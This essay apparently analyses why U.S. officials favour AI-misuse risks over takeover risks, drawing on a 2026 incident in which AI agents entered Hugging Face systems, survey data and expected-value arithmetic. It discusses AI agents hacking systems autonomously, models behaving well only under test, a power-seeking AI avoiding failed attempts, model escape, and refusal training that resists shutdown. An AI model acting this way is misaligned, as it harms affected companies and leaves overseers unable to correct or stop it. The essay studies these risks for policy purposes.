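Congress is slow to pass laws about AI in general, not only laws about losing control of it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. The years of requests for a law on DNA screening are another example.

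### Focus groups before and after

The intrusion also changed how one group of researchers tried to persuade the public. In late July and mid-August, the research company Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to show how they felt about a message as they listened. Engagious reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

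The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face intrusion. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect", that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering, and that many were horrified.

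Most participants had not heard of the intrusion beforehand, even though OpenAI had announced it weeks earlier, so news coverage probably explains little of the difference between the rounds. This also suggests that an event persuades few people unless someone tells them about it directly.

But Engagious changed several things at once, so the new script might have done better even without the intrusion. It dropped three messengers whom conservatives may distrust, acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. No control group heard the new script without the intrusion.

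Small groups also produce large differences by chance. Suppose three out of ten conservatives found the first script convincing and seven out of ten found the second convincing. Even if the scripts were equally persuasive, a gap at least this large would occur about 18% of the time.

The script's "future problems" included people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI threatening humans on its own. Participants may therefore have become more worried about misuse, takeover or both. Still, the second round is some evidence against the absurdity heuristic, because its participants compared the intrusion to *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* but found catastrophe more plausible than the first round's participants had.

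None of the people who heard Engagious's script were officials. A senator's staff will also have heard of the intrusion already, so an advocate who describes it to them adds less than the script did for people hearing about it for the first time.

### An event, a warning and a possible hacker

Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press that Congress acts only after an alarming event: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The intrusion did little known damage, but it had high signal value because it suggested that worse could follow. It led to speeches, an inquiry and a hearing, so officials evidently take an interest even when no malicious human is involved.

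Interest is not the same as action, however. The table compares three episodes from 2026.

| Episode | Malicious person? | Had harm occurred? | Federal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: weak safeguards on two Anthropic models | Yes, a possible hacker | None that the government cited | An order that led to both models going offline |
| July: Hugging Face intrusion | No | Yes | Bills, a Senate inquiry and a hearing |
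| September: Coxon's warning | No | No | Calls for action and, three weeks later, a voluntary accord |

The June episode is the best evidence here that misuse still gets a stronger response. According to Lieu, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive after the government decided that the models' safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Such safeguards mostly stop users from getting dangerous help, so the main fear was presumably misuse. The government acted on this fear before any catastrophe, whereas the intrusion had led to no binding federal rule more than four months later.

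The comparison is unfair in two ways, though. The Commerce Department could use an existing law, while Congress would have to pass a new one. The government could also interrupt customers' access to Anthropic's models, but an order after OpenAI's announcement could not have stopped the intrusion, which had ended eight days earlier. Lieu draws a different lesson from the June order, which is that the government needs an option between doing nothing and a complete shutdown.

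Coxon's warning is harder to fit into Warner's theory, because nothing new had happened. One explanation is that he gave up money, which made his warning more credible because an insincere person is less likely to do that. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that AI researchers really believe their work could kill everyone, and that a resignation like Coxon's is ten times as likely if they do. The resignation should raise the official's estimate to 91%.

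Coxon's resignation is evidence that the researchers are sincere, but they could still be wrong. An official might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the researchers believe in it and 2% if they don't. The resignation would then raise the official's overall estimate only from 6% to about 9%. Coxon may also have had little equity to lose after four months. His sacrifice may have mattered more because it made an interesting story than because it changed anyone's estimate.

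Coxon's warning also came after the intrusion, and he seems to have relied on that event to make his point. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) quotes him asking people to imagine much more capable future AIs with "the same independent volition". This would be easier for an official who had just read about 700 agents attacking a company. The intrusion may therefore have made Coxon's warning believable, and he may have helped officials see why it mattered. If so, neither the intrusion nor the warning would have had the same effect alone, and it makes little sense to divide September's concern between them.

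LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites people familiar with the Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks who said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation for their bill. But BNN Bloomberg reported that by late July, more than a month before Coxon resigned, Thune was already saying that work on the bill had been under way for some time. The resignation may have made the talks more urgent, but it can't have started them. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

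### Who is responsible when AI goes rogue?

Officials who heard about an attack without a human attacker still looked for a human to hold responsible. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Hawley asking Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" At the hearing, Hawley compared AI agents to any other product and said people who make a reckless product should answer for the damage. His planned bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

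This could mean that officials find a danger easier to take seriously when they can blame someone, in this case a careless company instead of a terrorist. But there is also a practical reason to focus on the company, since a court can't fine or imprison a model, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test more carefully.

The law also makes officials look for human intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws can be hard to apply to AI agents because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote with people in mind. He recommended *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the damage even if no one intended it or was careless. Liu reports that a non-profit group had sued OpenAI the day before, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's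 systems without permission.

Some proposals, unlike Hawley's liability bill, do not depend on blame. The kill-switch bill is mainly about stopping a system, and Hawley and Blumenthal's older bill would have the Energy Department test AI for dangers including loss of control. Democrats on the subcommittee concentrated on mandatory standards and reviews. Officials can apparently respond to AI risks even when they have no culprit to blame.

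Speakers also kept bringing up misuse at a hearing that was supposed to be about rogue AI. Senator Ashley Moody asked about fraud and harm to children. Kurt Gaudette, from the industrial security company Dragos, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system guided a human attacker and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Hawley's bill would also make clear that people who use AI agents to commit crimes face the criminal penalties for hacking. Lawmakers may see misuse and rogue AI as part of one subject, AI systems that hack.

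### Other reasons for concern to rise in 2026

The elections of November 2026 could explain much of the gap between words and action. A member of Congress who calls for AI safety in September gets attention from voters and risks almost nothing. But when Coxon resigned, the House was due to meet for only four more days before a six-week recess, so it had hardly any time for votes. We would expect many statements and few laws in those weeks even if officials were sincerely terrified.

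The weeks between the election and January are a better test of whether Congress will act, because the campaign is over. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass his bill in that time, but it was still in committee in late November. The next Congress will be an even better test, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest position there. If they also fail to act, it will be hard to blame a lack of time before an election.

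Media coverage may explain why the response was stronger in September than in July. In August, most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the intrusion, so probably few voters were contacting their representatives about it. Coxon's post, however, went viral. Officials may have responded to the public's sudden interest without finding the warning more persuasive than the intrusion.

AI companies were also asking for regulation. OpenAI lobbied congressional offices for a safety law on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. Three days later, Amodei said the industry had to slow down, and Altman agreed. An official who called for new rules that week might have been responding to Coxon, to the intrusion, or to the industry's unusual request for regulation.

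Finally, AI was becoming more capable throughout the year, and other companies' models had also hacked outside systems. Suppose 10% of members of Congress publicly supported strict rules in January, and this share was already rising by two percentage points a month as AI improved. It would have reached 26% by September without the intrusion or Coxon. If the actual figure was 35%, the intrusion, the resignation, the election and the lobbying together would account for only nine points of the increase.

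An experiment could avoid most of these problems by giving state legislators the same account of the intrusion, except that some would read that criminals had directed the 700 agents and others would read that nobody had.

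## Is giving misuse priority a bias or sound judgement?

Officials can make a good case for putting misuse first, and nobody has shown that those who do so are biased. Giving AI takeover almost no attention is harder to justify, because a small chance of an enormous disaster can matter more than a larger chance of a smaller one. Which matters more depends heavily on how much of each danger a policy could remove, and very little is known about this for takeover.

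### What would show a bias

If officials want to prevent as much harm as possible, their priorities should depend on how likely each danger is, how much damage it would do, and how much of the risk a policy would remove for its cost. By this standard, a ranking of dangers is biased if anything other than these three factors changes it, or if it stays the same when one of them changes a lot.

| What changes in the briefing | Should the official's priorities change? |
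|---|---|
| The extremists get a name, but no extra members, money or skills | No |
| The extremists turn out to have attacked before | Yes, because they may attack again |
| The takeover story now resembles a famous film | No |
| The chance of an attack falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Yes, preventing it should be worth about a tenth as much |
| The remedy for takeover becomes more expensive | Yes, but the official's estimate of the danger should stay the same |

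A 1998 comparison of radon and nuclear waste by Peter Sandman and colleagues is a good model for such a test. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes the two risks as having the same probability and consequences, but radon seeps into houses naturally, whereas people can be blamed for nuclear waste. Participants found the waste much more threatening and were much keener to act. Having someone to be angry with made nearly as much difference as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk.

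Even this result can be explained without bias. Zeckhauser and Sunstein point out that people may want compensation for the outrage itself, on top of the danger. Similarly, an official might put misuse first because they think governments have a special duty to stop people from wronging each other. This is a moral view rather than a miscalculation, though it wouldn't justify telling colleagues that misuse is more likely.

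Nobody appears to have run a test like Sandman's on officials with AI as the subject. The experiments on culprits, vivid examples and disliked remedies give reasons to suspect a bias, but a judgement with a psychological cause can still be right. For example, an evolved fear of snakes may make a hiker jump back from one that is in fact venomous.

A psychological cause can make a judgement worthless as evidence. If officials would prefer misuse stories whether or not misuse was the greater danger, we can't learn from their preference which danger is greater. The same is true of people who worry about takeover because they grew up reading science fiction. In both cases we have to examine the dangers themselves to compare them.

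### The case for putting misuse first

Criminals and extremists already use AI, so officials can count the cases and see whether they are getting worse. Misuse also requires much less capable AI than takeover does. A system that could never run a government can still help someone break into a hospital's computers, so serious misuse will probably come first.

Attackers who fail will often try again in a different way, so past intent is some evidence of future harm. Governments are also well prepared to respond, with police forces, intelligence agencies, public health departments and laws against hacking and murder. An extra million dollars to counter misuse can pay for trained investigators next month, whereas an agency for preventing takeover would first have to work out what to inspect.

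Safeguards against misuse are also easier to test than safeguards against takeover. If a company sends its chatbot 1,000 randomly chosen requests for help with weapons and the chatbot refuses them all, the company can be 95% confident that the chatbot would answer fewer than about 0.3% of similar requests (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). Attackers will think of requests that aren't similar, so the test doesn't prove the chatbot is safe, but the company can keep adding new kinds of requests to it.

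Tests for misalignment are less informative because a misaligned system might behave well only while it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned. If a misaligned system would pass the test half the time and an aligned one would always pass, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If a misaligned system would also always pass, the chance stays at 10% however many tests the system passes.

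Some experts also think takeover is unlikely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control. If they are right, officials should concentrate on how people use AI, and will have time to correct their mistakes.

Brookings also argued in July 2025 that researchers and policymakers should spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. But its argument relied partly on the claim that there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, so this part of the argument no longer holds.

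Narayanan and Kapoor's view has held up better, because armies and ministries won't necessarily adopt AI quickly when laboratories make rapid progress. But the story of the research company begins inside an AI company, where adoption has been fastest.

### Disasters that leave no record

The argument from precedent is weak for rare disasters, which usually haven't happened yet. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year has an 82% chance of not happening in twenty years. ChatGPT came out four years ago, and even if the risk of takeover were 1% a year, there would be a 96% chance of four years without one. So the absence of a takeover so far is very weak evidence that the risk is zero rather than 1% a year.

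An official who waits for a completed takeover before acting in effect decides never to act. Waiting for an example is reasonable for dangers that people can survive and learn from. Air travel, for example, became very safe partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their procedures.

People might learn about loss of control in the same way from smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. But we can't rely on getting a series of increasingly serious warnings. A system that wanted power and understood its situation would have reason to avoid failed attempts, since each one would make people more careful.

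None of this shows that takeover is likely. Officials could imagine many unprecedented disasters, and most will never happen. The lack of a record only means that officials have to judge takeover by other evidence, such as how AI systems behave in experiments and whether developers can correct them. Officials who dismiss that evidence because it isn't a precedent are making a mistake, even if takeover never happens.

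### When people ignore the odds

Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) gives a reason to think that vivid threats could receive too much attention. When people feel strong emotions about a bad outcome, they tend to focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how likely it is. Sunstein argues that this *probability neglect* can lead governments to spend a lot of money for little benefit.

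In a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was losing $20, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein found a similar pattern when they asked 67 Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half the descriptions were plain, and the other half were of a gruesome and painful cancer that ate away at the body's organs.

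| Average amount students would pay | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| To remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| To remove a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

Students given the plain description would pay about four times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, but the size of the risk made almost no difference to what students given the gruesome one would pay. Each group had only 13 to 20 students, so the exact amounts don't mean much. But if officials react this way, they could spend nearly as much to prevent a vividly described bioterrorist attack at odds of 1 in 10,000 as at odds of 1 in 100.

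However, probability neglect can distort judgements about takeover as well as misuse. Human extinction is also a dreadful outcome, and a sceptic could say that people who fear AI takeover are the ones ignoring the odds. People are prone to this error about whichever danger upsets them more, which is probably misuse for many officials but surely takeover for some campaigners.

Sunstein also allows an exception when nobody can assign a probability to an outcome, in which case it may be sensible to concentrate on the worst case. This fits takeover fairly well because the experts' estimates are so far apart. But an engineered disease could also have a terrible worst case, so the exception doesn't settle which risk should come first.

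### The response to September 2001

The reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the best-known example of people responding badly to a vivid threat. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, argued that fear of flying led many Americans to drive instead, and that about 1,600 of them died as a result, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

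Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes in the year after the September 11 attacks with the average for 1996 to 2000, allowing for a slight rise earlier in 2001. He found 1,505 more than expected. At an average of 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is about 1,595 additional deaths. Fatal crashes returned to normal after twelve months, about when the extra driving stopped.

If people did switch to driving to stay safe, it was a poor choice. By Gigerenzer's figures, driving 12 miles is about as dangerous as taking one nonstop flight. A 600-mile drive is therefore about as dangerous as 50 flights, so terrorism would have had to make flying 50 times as dangerous before driving that far became safer.

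Other researchers doubt that fear of flying caused so many deaths. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* argues that the design of Gigerenzer's earlier study, which covered only three months, could not test the claim. National totals can show that people flew less and that more people died on the roads, but not that the people who died were the ones who had been flying less.

In 2009, Jenny Su and colleagues argued that driving had not increased unusually after the September 11 attacks. According to *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019), Su's team found that Americans' mileage had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1970, almost exactly its growth in the last three months of 2001. Road deaths rose significantly only in the north-east, where the attacks took place, so the team suggested that stress had made people there drive worse.

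Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied with figures for each state in *9/11, Act II* (2012). Ayton and colleagues report that monthly driving rose by 27 miles per person after the attacks, compared with a usual increase of 10 miles. Road deaths rose most where driving had increased most, whether or not the state was near New York. This makes stress a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't show that any particular driver would otherwise have flown.

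Attacks elsewhere have had different effects. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, Spaniards took fewer trains but didn't drive more, and road deaths fell. After the 2005 London bombings, Ayton and colleagues found 7% fewer underground journeys than expected and 11% more cycling on the roads surveyed. Cycling casualties were 214 higher than expected in the second half of the year, but car casualties showed no detectable increase. Fear seems to cause this kind of harm only when a more dangerous alternative is readily available.

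Governments can overreact as well. Zeckhauser and Sunstein thought American spending on airline security was out of proportion to the reduction in risk, since tests had repeatedly shown that screeners missed weapons. Mueller (2004), in *A False Sense of Insecurity?*, noted that no terrorist attack other than September 11 had killed more than 329 people, and argued that extreme events are often aberrations. But officials in 2001 couldn't know whether September 11 was one, and better security may be one reason why no attack of that size followed.

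Some of the public's fear was reasonable too. For *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (2003), Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed 973 Americans in November 2001. Those within 100 miles of the World Trade Center rated their risk from terrorism higher than other Americans did, but not their risk from other violent crime. Their memories of the attack may have been more vivid, but New York was also a likely target.

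If people used AI to carry out a successful attack, officials would probably spend much more on preventing another of the same kind, even if they had learned little about how likely one was. Some of the money and staff could come from work on dangers that had not yet caused a disaster.

### Which danger do experts put first?

The most detailed expert comparison is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. The 272 participants considered 24 risks over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they estimated the chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years.

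| Risk | Chance with no new measures | Chance with practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | about 17% | 9% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is misuse, and AI pursuing its own goals is misalignment. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or an accident. Counting it as misuse would suggest that experts put misuse far ahead, and counting it as misalignment would suggest the opposite, but neither conclusion would be justified.

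Without that category, the experts put misuse ahead of misalignment by about four percentage points. That lead is small given that the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 28%, and that different sets of experts rated the two risks. It only weakly supports the national security practitioners, who also put misuse first.

The definition of a catastrophe also favours misuse. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that cost just over $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore count the same as human extinction. If misalignment is more likely to cause the worst outcomes, it could deserve a higher priority despite its slightly lower percentage.

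A reader commenting on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* wondered whether the estimates would change much if they covered every cause of such disasters and not just AI. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack were 15% without AI and 21% with it. Safeguards on AI could then remove at most six percentage points. The risk from misaligned AI has no such baseline, because it would not exist without AI.

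The experts expected practical measures to remove about 43% of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks, and 47% of the risk from AI pursuing its own goals. If they are right, misuse is not much easier to prevent, contrary to one of the main arguments for putting it first. But each expert may have had different measures in mind, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well any particular safeguard would work.

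O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked 4,260 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. Another 10% gave answers that the survey team coded as "misuse", meaning incorrect or inappropriate use, such as relying on AI for a task it does badly.

The 3% doesn't include the 4% who mentioned alignment and control or the 1% who mentioned people losing their power to act. Adding these gives up to 8%, which is not far below the figure for malicious use. The survey took place in June and July 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and only about 5% of the people invited completed it. It also asked for a single worry, not how likely researchers think a takeover is, and someone who put the chance at 5% might still worry most about fraud.

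Forecasters with good records tend to be less worried than specialists. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered disease by 2100 at 0.01%, and specialists in biological risks put it at 1%. The superforecasters' estimate for AI was therefore 38 times their estimate for engineered disease, while the AI experts' estimate was only three times that of the biological specialists.

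This suggests that the ranking depends on the size of the disaster. Without contradicting themselves, experts can expect misuse to cause more disasters that kill a million people and AI to be the likelier cause of human extinction. It isn't a clean comparison of takeover with misuse, though, because people could use AI to cause extinction deliberately, and someone could engineer a disease without AI.

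More discussion doesn't seem to resolve the disagreement. In a follow-up project, researchers brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of reading and debate, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

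Specialists know more about the technology than superforecasters do, but people who already fear AI may be more likely to specialise in its dangers. Superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, which may not prepare them well to predict something that has never happened. Officials have no obvious reason to ignore either group.

### Multiplying probability, deaths and prevention

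An official could compare two policies with a simple formula:

*expected lives saved = probability of the disaster × deaths if it happens × share of the risk the policy removes*

All the inputs in this table are illustrative, and the takeover is assumed to kill everyone.

| Policy | Probability | Deaths | Share of risk removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against misuse | 2% | 1 million | 30% | 6,000 |
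| Against takeover | 0.5% | 8 billion | 0.1% | 40,000 |
| Against takeover, if it works less well | 0.5% | 8 billion | 0.01% | 4,000 |

In the first two rows, the misuse policy addresses a danger four times as likely and removes a share of it 300 times as large, but the takeover policy still saves more lives because a takeover puts far more lives at risk. In the last row, the misuse policy saves more. The two policies save the same number of lives when the takeover policy removes 0.015% of the takeover risk.

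No test could distinguish a policy that removes 0.1% of the risk of takeover from one that removes 0.01%. An official who thought the two equally likely should use the average, 0.055%, which means an expected 22,000 lives saved and still favours the takeover policy. But a policy might also increase the risk, for example by slowing down the most careful companies while others carry on. If it were just as likely to raise the risk by 0.1% as to lower it by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be zero.

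The example also leaves out the worst kinds of misuse. If there were a 0.01% chance of an engineered disease that kills a billion people, and the misuse policy removed 30% of that risk too, the policy would save another 30,000 lives in expectation. Its total would be 36,000, nearly as many as the takeover policy saves in the second row. Much of the case for putting takeover first therefore depends on misuse being unable to kill a large part of humanity.

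The comparison also depends on cost. If the takeover policy costs ten times as much, it saves 4,000 lives instead of 40,000 for the same money, and the misuse policy again saves more.

Some people distrust this arithmetic because anyone can make a danger seem important by claiming it would kill billions. They are right to demand evidence for the probability, since a 1 in a trillion chance of killing everyone is less than one expected death. But 0.5% is far higher than that, and Congress decided to look for dangerous asteroids when the chance of a large impact was about 0.1% per century.

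Even an official who is sure that misuse is the bigger problem shouldn't necessarily spend the next dollar on it. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on preventing misuse and $10 million on preventing takeover. The most useful measures against misuse are probably already funded, while some good research on controlling AI systems may not be. Spending the next $1 million on preventing takeover could then do more good, and the government would still be spending over 90 times as much on misuse.

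### Are misuse and misalignment separate dangers?

All of these comparisons assume that officials can deal with one danger at a time. *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a talk based on research at OpenAI, argues that officials should stop separating misuse from misalignment. As AI systems become more independent, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. It will then behave much like a system that chose the harmful aim on its own.

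Ngo points out that misuse and takeover also pose many similar technical problems. A company can use many of the same tools to monitor what users ask of its models and what the models do. Searching for a hidden trigger that a saboteur has planted in a model is much like searching for the circumstances in which a deceptive model would change its behaviour. Securing a model's weights protects against both thieves and the model's own escape.

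Safeguards like these make the choice between the two dangers less important. Using the same illustrative probabilities and deaths, a monitoring system that removed 10% of the misuse risk and 0.05% of the takeover risk would save 2,000 lives from misuse and 20,000 from takeover. Officials who cared only about misuse could support the system to prevent misuse, and it would also protect people from takeover even if those officials didn't believe in that risk.

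Ngo would replace the distinction between misuse and takeover with a *misaligned coalition*, a group of people and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately. The group might be a terrorist cell or a law-breaking company, and Ngo thinks it usually wouldn't matter whether the people or the AI systems were in charge. But this leaves out criminals who want money rather than power, and it does matter who is in charge when the remedy is arrest or deterrence.

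The size of the coalition behind a threat can matter more than whether a human leads it, because misuse by a small group and misuse by a government can call for opposite policies. Publishing the weights of powerful models looks reckless if the main danger is a small group of terrorists. But Ngo suggests that publishing them may help if the main danger is a government that builds biological weapons, because the government will have powerful AI anyway and everyone else needs it for defence.

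Some safeguards also reduce one danger while increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that making a system follow human aims more reliably can make it more useful to a terrorist. Training it to refuse harmful orders can reduce misuse, but a system that can refuse a terrorist might also refuse an engineer who wants to correct it or shut it down.

Suppose such training cut the risk of misuse by 30% but raised the risk of takeover by 0.02% of its current level. With the same illustrative figures, it would prevent 6,000 deaths from misuse and cause 8,000 from takeover, but an agency responsible only for misuse would record it as a success.
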